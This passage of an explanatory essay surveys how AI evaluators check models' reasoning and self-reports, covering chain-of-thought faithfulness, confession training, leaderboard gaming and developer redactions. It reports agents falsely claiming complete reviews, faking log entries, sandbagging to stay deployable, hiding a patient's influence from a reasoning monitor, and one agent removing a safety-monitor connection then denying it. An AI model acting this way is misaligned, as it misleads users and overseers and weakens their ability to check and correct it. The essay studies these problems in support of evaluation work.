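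*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether the problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial, by looking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the question names the rivers in the opposite order. If it supports each answer with a different argument, the model probably came up with at least one of the arguments after choosing its answer. The study found such contradictions even in models trained to reason at length, though less often than in other models.

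### What counts as unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with false reasoning. A model's answer depends on too many calculations to list in a few paragraphs. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation when they answered also made them mention hints far more often.

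Their distinction matters for judging whether reasoning explains an answer at all, but it helps less when an evaluator needs to know about one particular influence. Suppose a model recommends a drug because the patient asked for it, but its reasoning lists only three sound medical grounds. Every sentence may be true, yet a reader who wants to know whether the model gives in to patients will reach the wrong conclusion.

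Disclosure also seems to depend on the kind of influence. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a model could have a low average disclosure rate and still disclose most of the hints that do damage. Young's figures give only mixed support for this, because models disclosed a stolen answer key more often than a professor's opinion by Claude Sonnet 4's count, but less often by the keyword method. Neither test provides much evidence about serious misconduct, because using a hint in a multiple-choice test is easy and has no consequences for anyone.

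### When a task needs the reasoning

When a hint gives away the answer, a model can copy it without writing anything, so its reasoning may contain no trace of the hint. In August 2025, METR responded to the pessimistic results with a harder test, in which models could answer a question only by using a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, if a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. If a clue is in code, for instance, a model that can't decode it in a single step has to write down some of the intermediate steps, and a reader can see them.

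METR's result is encouraging for complicated misconduct, such as a plan to disable a monitoring system over many steps, which would be hard to carry out without writing some of it down. It is less reassuring about a small bias towards a user's opinion. The result also depends on what a model can do without writing, and Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models could.

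Some of the most recent measurements come from OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which nobody told the model to hide anything. The monitor answered three types of question: whether a hint or other change had influenced the answer, which steps the model had taken, and whether its work had some property, such as cheating. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

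For most lengths of reasoning, the monitor scored lower when reading Astra's reasoning than when reading that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. When the two models wrote similar amounts, the gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but not on every task. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

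Astra's actions and final answers, however, were more informative than Sol's. On the same health questions, its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. The most useful evidence can therefore be in different places for different models. An evaluator who reads only the reasoning could conclude that Astra had become less open about the patient's influence, even though its final answers had become more open about it. Still, a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

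Other developers report related problems. Google DeepMind has called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman. Anthropic's internal tests also found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Because each company uses its own tests, these results can't be used to determine which company's models produce the most informative reasoning, and outside evaluators often lack the raw text needed to find out.

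Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to leave out what is penalised while keeping the behaviour. This damage is not inevitable. OpenAI analysed training in which it had accidentally graded reasoning, and presented evidence that monitoring had not suffered. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis, including that evidence.

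### Comparison with an unsupported diagnosis

Invented progress in an agent's log resembles a diagnosis that no test result supports. Suppose an insurer's claim lists diabetes, but the patient's chart contains no blood sugar result or other sign of the disease. The insurer receives the extra payment unless someone checks the chart, just as the agent passes unless the judge checks the screenshots. In both cases the evaluator may already have access to better evidence. Hospital records could expose the false stroke diagnoses described earlier only once auditors looked for a matching hospital stay. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had the screenshots and still passed many failed runs.

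The screenshots are better evidence than most medical charts. They come from the website, which the agent cannot edit, while a doctor who gains from heavier coding may have written the chart. They can also directly contradict a claim, whereas a missing blood test doesn't prove that the patient is healthy. The result may be in another clinic's files, and doctors diagnose some illnesses, such as depression, without a laboratory test. The missing test is more like an agent's claim to have checked a page that appears nowhere in its log than like the wrong hotel date.

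Medicare researchers know what an extra diagnosis is worth and have estimates of how many extra diagnoses insurers record. *Gaming the Judge* estimates only what a false statement is worth to an agent, which is the reward b in the inflation model.

The comparison works less well for hidden influences. A doctor may diagnose heart failure because the insurer's software suggested it, then write a note that cites only swollen ankles and breathlessness. An auditor can check whether the patient has heart failure, but can't repeat the appointment without the software to see whether the doctor would still have made the diagnosis. An evaluator can run that test on a model by asking it the same question many times with and without the hint. The evaluator then relies less on the model's own account, but only for the influences they thought to test.

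## Experiments on what AI models report about themselves

An evaluator can also ask a model what it did, what it can do, or what it tends to do, such as agree with users who are wrong. The evaluator can compare each answer with something the model did not write. To check what an agent did, the evaluator can read a log of the commands it ran. To check a claimed ability, the evaluator can set the task and mark the result. Tendencies are harder to check because no single event proves or disproves one, so researchers often train a known tendency into a model and then ask the model about it.

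### Models predicting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. For instance, they asked a model whether its answer to a prompt would be an odd or even number, then gave it that prompt in a separate conversation and compared its prediction with its answer. Without special training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

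A model could improve like this just by learning general patterns in its own answers, which an outsider could learn too. The researchers therefore trained Meta's Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. This is reasonable evidence that Llama had some information about itself that GPT-4o could not get from the examples.

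The trained GPT-4o was still wrong about half the time, even though the questions were about short, simple answers. Models could not predict properties of longer outputs such as stories. These models are also two years old. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions whether models have this ability unless they are trained to predict their own outputs.

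The same method works for abilities, since an evaluator can ask a model whether it would get a question right and then mark its answer. But once the evaluator has marked enough answers, the model's estimate adds little. Self-reports would be most useful for abilities that are expensive or dangerous to test, but those self-reports are also the hardest to check.

### Asking about a habit that researchers trained in

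In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe the behaviour, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure", according to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

What AI models report about themselves depends heavily on the question. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested 14 models with trained-in quirks on three prompts, and how often they confessed varied greatly with both the quirk and the prompt. A control model with no implanted quirk also confessed to specific, alarming goals, mostly about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details of those goals came largely from the wording of the question.

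In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving measured how often models confess to habits that nobody trained into them. For four habits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, Llama 3.3 70B confessed in response to seven or eight of 40 questions. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models confessed at most once in 40.

A false confession rate of 20 percent makes confessions unreliable evidence of a rare trait. Suppose an evaluator questions 100 models, of which five have the trait and admit it. If a fifth of the other 95 falsely confess, 19 of the 24 confessions are false. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, however, because ordinary models sometimes invent citations even if no researcher has trained them to.

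Denials are also hard to interpret. Cooney and colleagues found that researchers often can't verify that a model trained to lie believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to give a wrong date, for example, may have come to treat that date as correct, in which case its answer is a mistake rather than a lie. Using a second model to spot lies does not yet solve this problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that detectors trained on examples of lies barely beat untrained ones on unfamiliar cases.

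### Claims of finished work

Reports of past actions are easier to check, because researchers can compare them with a log of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to five jobs that each involved reading a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. In the prompt, they asked the agent to explain what its review had covered. A program then used the log to list the files the agent had opened, and a model judge compared the list with the agent's report.

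The standard was generous, since an agent only had to see one distinctive line of a file to count as having opened it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. About 80 percent of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The table shows four of the models, with 100 runs each.

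| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap disclosed | Gap not mentioned | Complete review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |

Grok made the fewest explicit false claims of all 12 models, but mostly because its reviews didn't mention the files it had skipped. Opus's reviews always included a statement on the subject, which was usually false. Grok therefore looks the most honest of the 12 if an evaluator counts only false statements, but Opus does if omissions also count, even though 59 percent of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

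The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose demanding material partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse.

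Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied ordinary work instead. They compared 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of those sessions. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The closest figure from Smyth and colleagues is 55 percent of all runs, but the two studies used different tasks and counted different things. Yang and colleagues included mistaken technical explanations, for example.

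They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69 percent of these overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent added code to set up a database and told the user that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent then found that its code had discarded every database command. A log of the agent's edits would have supported part of its report, since it had edited the files, but someone had to run the program to refute the rest.

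Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time, counting only the claims that users noticed.

An AI agent can give a correct answer without having done the work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked agents' logs on 97 tasks and found that Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol in half. Usually the agent gave a value that matched the answer key but appeared in nothing it had run or read, so grading by the answer key alone would have counted the run as a success. Of 21 GPT-Sol runs recorded as passes, 10 were of this kind, compared with one of 22 for Opus.

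Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to make false claims from graders who see only the final message, like the one that rewarded "done" in the earlier example. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has blamed similar graders for false claims by its earlier model o3. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. That doesn't prove the training failed. Those models might have misled the user more often without it, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having skipped part of a possible one.

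### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed rewarding honest reports separately. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe the method and some later results. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer as usual.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession. The model lists the objectives that a good answer should have met, says whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties.
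3. A judge scores the confession for honesty alone.
4. Training reinforces honest confessions, without changing the reward for the original answer.

Suppose a model earns one point by cheating on a programming task. If it lost that point by confessing honestly, training would tend to reinforce denial. If the task and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps the point and can earn another for admitting that it cheated. In the inflation model, the part of the reward b that comes from the task falls to zero, because a favourable confession no longer earns anything on the task.

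A model could still score higher by denying that it cheated if its denials often fooled the confession judge. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to score well, because a model that may be unable to solve a hard problem can easily point to the line of code where it cheated, and a judge can easily check that line. If false denials fool the judge half the time, honesty scores higher on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest confessions.

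One experiment trained a model to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that counted badly judged the letters. During training, the first model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, and the judge caught fewer and fewer of the wrong counts. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, in which it reported whether it had followed the instructions, yet the share of failures that the model admitted rose to nearly 100 percent. The experiment had no comparison run with training on the task but not on confessions, so it does not show how much of the rise came from rewarding confessions.

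The researchers also compared the model's confessions before and after training, using tests unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say so and to count it as a failed objective, while the untrained version was more often unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. The model more often failed to confess when it was confused about its answer than when it had broken a rule on purpose.

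*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's original results as "low false negative rates", meaning that the method missed few violations. Readers need to know what such a rate is a share of. If a model breaks a rule in 10 of 100 answers and admits six of those violations, the four it doesn't admit are 4 percent of all answers but 40 percent of the violations.

Other work supports training for honesty more clearly than it supports separating the rewards. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave it tasks with a second goal, such as getting a user to reveal an email address, and told it to keep that goal secret. When asked directly, the model always denied having such a goal before the training and almost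 always admitted it afterwards. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of cases where it had no secret goal.

That experiment used no separate reward, so some improvement is possible without one. It also tested something narrower than a disposition, because the secret goal was in the model's instructions and the model admitted to the goal whether or not it had acted on it. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried training a separate honest channel, but it did no better than training the model's ordinary answers to be honest. A direct test of OpenAI's idea would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with separate rewards and one with a single combined reward, and compare their confessions.

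Separate rewards also leave a developer free to release whichever version of a model gives the most reassuring self-reports, which would favour denial again.

### When a model recognises a test

After confession training, the model's confessions generally improved in OpenAI's tests, but they appeared to get worse in one. That test's prompt warned that OpenAI would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 percent, and the model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the confession disclosed the wrong answers but not the attempt to stay under the limit. An evaluator reading such a confession could conclude that the model was unable to answer the questions.

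In that test, the prompt spelled out the consequences of a high score. A model might also infer from subtler signs that it is being tested, and then report its work more carefully than it would for a customer. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this by using neutral prompts and not questioning the agent afterwards. If agents make more false claims when they think nobody is checking, the study's rates are too low. To find out, researchers could give agents the same files with and without signs of a test, then compare the reports with the logs. The 37 percent that Yang and colleagues found in real sessions at least shows that false reports also occur outside tests.

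An agent that expects an inspection may also interfere with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. Some of those agents expected the scorer to read their logs and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear signs of faked actions. A log is therefore an independent check only if the agent cannot write to it.

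### An agent that denied removing a monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent in its own operations had given a user a false report. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent was assigned to move a program to a new system. It removed the program's connection to a safety monitor to match an example it was following, then told the user that it had not.

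Comparing the program's code before and after the move would show whether the connection was gone, so nobody had to rely on the agent's answer. The agent's reasons are harder to establish. OpenAI said the behaviour could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

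## Cases where developers supply the scores and the context

The code that could settle what that agent did belongs to OpenAI, and the public knows about the incident only because OpenAI disclosed it. Much of what outsiders know about AI models reaches them in this way. Before a score or a safety claim becomes public, the developer can usually choose:

- Which version of the model to test. One product name can cover several models. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR had to clarify in a comment that it had tested the "thinking" version.
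- Which settings and tools to allow. A model that can run code and try each problem ten times will usually outscore the same model answering once without tools.
- Which results to publish.
- Which documents and data to show an outside evaluator.
- What the evaluator may say afterwards, if the evaluator agreed to such terms in exchange for access.

A developer can make all these choices in its own favour without writing a false sentence.

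### Publishing the best of many private tests

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a standard formula:

chance that model A beats model B = skill of A ÷ (skill of A + skill of B)

The formula can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with some of the same other models. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of votes.

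Companies could also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of the site's contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find out who was testing privately, the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site in early 2025. Shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

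Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises the expected score even if the variants are equally good. If their scores follow a bell curve, then on average

gain from publishing the best = k × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the variants' scores. The multiplier k grows slowly with the number of variants the company tests, from 0.56 for two to 2.25 for 50. The table shows the average gain for three spreads.

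| Variants tested | Gain if the spread is 5 points | Gain if it is 27 points | Gain if it is 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 37 |
| 10 | 8 | 42 | 100 |
| 20 | 9 | 50 | 121 |
| 27 | 10 | 54 | 130 |
| 50 | 11 | 61 | 146 |

The dispute between the researchers and LMArena is mostly about the spread in the variants' scores. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and, elsewhere in the paper, about 50 points from testing 20. The first figure requires a spread of 65 points and the second a spread of 27, so they can't both come from the same simulation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a spread of about 5.

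A spread of 5 points is close to what luck alone would produce with 3,000 votes, so LMArena's estimate seems to describe variants of equal quality, where one scores higher only because its voters happened to be more favorable. That advantage disappears as new votes come in. But a company's variants usually differ in quality too, and an advantage from a real difference will last.

The researchers tested both situations on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. That is true, but a company that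 publishes only the higher-scoring of two equal models still gains places until further votes correct the score. With margins of about 20 points, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average. The margins for the two different versions also overlap slightly, so luck may explain part of the larger gap.

LMArena also argues that if one variant really is better, a good benchmark should help its developer find it. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a description of the released model, but a weaker defence of the ranking. A company that tests 27 variants will usually rank above a university that submits one, even if their models are equally good on average. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, the ranking then partly measures gaming ability, which here means the capacity to build and test many variants.

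A variant can also be better at winning votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data, with 0, 30 or 70 percent of it from Chatbot Arena. On Arena-Hard, a test built from the site's prompts, the copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of contests against a Llama model. On a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the extra data brought no general improvement. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, not by the site's voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the live leaderboard from such training.

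Private tests supply this kind of data, because a company receives every prompt that visitors send to its variants. When the researchers increased their number of variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and found no private tests by academic labs. LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings. In its reply, LMArena does not dispute the count of Meta's variants.

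In response to the paper, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes correct for luck in the earlier score, but a company that chose from 27 models still has an advantage over one that entered a single model.

### When an evaluator has to take the developer's word

An outside evaluator who tests a model directly doesn't have to rely on the scores its developer chose to publish, but interpreting the results may require information that only the developer has. If a model fails a test of hacking skill, the evaluator can't tell from the failure alone whether the model is unable to hack or learned in training to fail such tests.

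When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" and reported that the answers raised its confidence in the results. According to Sato, the public version of the report left out further details and the exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

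Such assurances have some value because a company that lies in writing risks its reputation, and its own employees may know the truth. But these risks do less to prevent honest mistakes. Readers also need to see the wording to judge how strong an assurance is. For example, "We did not train the model to hide its abilities" would be a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of any such training".

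An evaluation may still rely on a developer's assurances after the evaluator has found a problem independently. In 2026 two employees, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes in a list of related news that METR has not verified the fixes, so the evidence for them still comes from OpenAI.

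A review of a company's report is further limited because the company also chose the arguments and most of the evidence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. METR criticised the report's staff survey for having too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had found in earlier research that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It could make these criticisms without seeing each answer. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep the rest of the evidence private.

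### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Later that year, METR had much more direct access to the evidence when it examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speedup came from AI doing part of the research. This matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less time to test each new model.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it received. The list includes metrics on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models,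 Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks into one scale had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

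This estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes that an earlier Anthropic document put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone with access only to released models would have had weaker evidence for the acceleration.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. Outsiders can do little to check this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

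Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report.

Training models to reason at length is a plausible rival explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed, in mid to late 2024. OpenAI introduced models trained this way at that time, and its coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the change. Anthropic may have received the same one-time boost a year later.

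METR's view of how the acceleration started is close to this, since it says that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It differs on why progress was still fast a year later. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. But readers can't check whether those data rule out a late boost from reasoning training. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

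Without internal data, estimates depend heavily on assumptions. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had earlier tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers from figures the company had published about its code. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Such estimates are difficult partly because researchers do more than write code. If other work takes up half their time and AI can't speed it up, even instant coding will only double what they get done.

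METR disclosed two problems with its process, according to Bot Mutiny. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached any conclusion on the subject. A member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

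The amount a company redacts is a poor measure of its openness. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a much lighter review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The table compares this review with METR's other work.

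| Subject of METR's work | What METR worked from | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | Tests of the model and OpenAI's written assurances | Details and wording of the assurances, some reasoning extracts |
| Automated research, Anthropic's February 2026 report | The report and some internal evidence from other projects | Internal tests, monitoring results and survey answers |
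| Misalignment, Anthropic's August 2026 report | The internal version of the report | No redactions to METR's review |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The misalignment review had no redactions, but METR had seen only one document. The acceleration assessment had the most important redactions because METR had seen much more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

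### A figure just below a threshold

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up research. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

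METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but it used the more favourable of two defensible descriptions and left out the uncertainty. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the error in such measurements. METR's later estimate had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds much more certain than the evidence allowed.

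The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the rate of progress as a threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

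In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Either basis is enough under the policy, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's reading of current progress. The timing doesn't prove that METR's report prompted the change.

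It is unclear which answer served Anthropic better, because rapid acceleration may worry regulators but please investors. Insurers have a simpler incentive to record more diagnoses.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees, who can explain what a document means or mention one that nobody thought to request. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, covers both sides of the dispute.

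OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as its reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents came to hack Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

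The accounts conflict about motive but may agree on some of the events. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have annoyed it. An outsider would need the messages, the policy and some record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to choose between these possibilities, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence.

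The three researchers also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may say as little as possible to evaluators. Whether staff have become more guarded is unknown. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident offers no evidence on this because it came out in late August, before the dismissals.

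### Why developers restrict access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would let others repeat it. An estimate of how much each research method had improved Anthropic's models would show competitors which methods to copy.

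Sharing secrets with an evaluator also gives attackers another place to steal them from. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

The argument about helping competitors is harder to assess because it combines a public interest with a private one. If rivals could copy Anthropic's methods, the whole industry might move faster, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. Keeping the methods secret also protects Anthropic's lead. The same redaction would serve both purposes, so it isn't evidence of which one mattered more.

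METR's terms partly deal with this by allowing it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, though METR says it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

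Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about material they can't see. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for this project, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs companies to give it access. METR says the developers it has worked with have provided access and free use of their models, and it acknowledged in its November assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Unless a law requires access, a company that dislikes one assessment can refuse to allow another.

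### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

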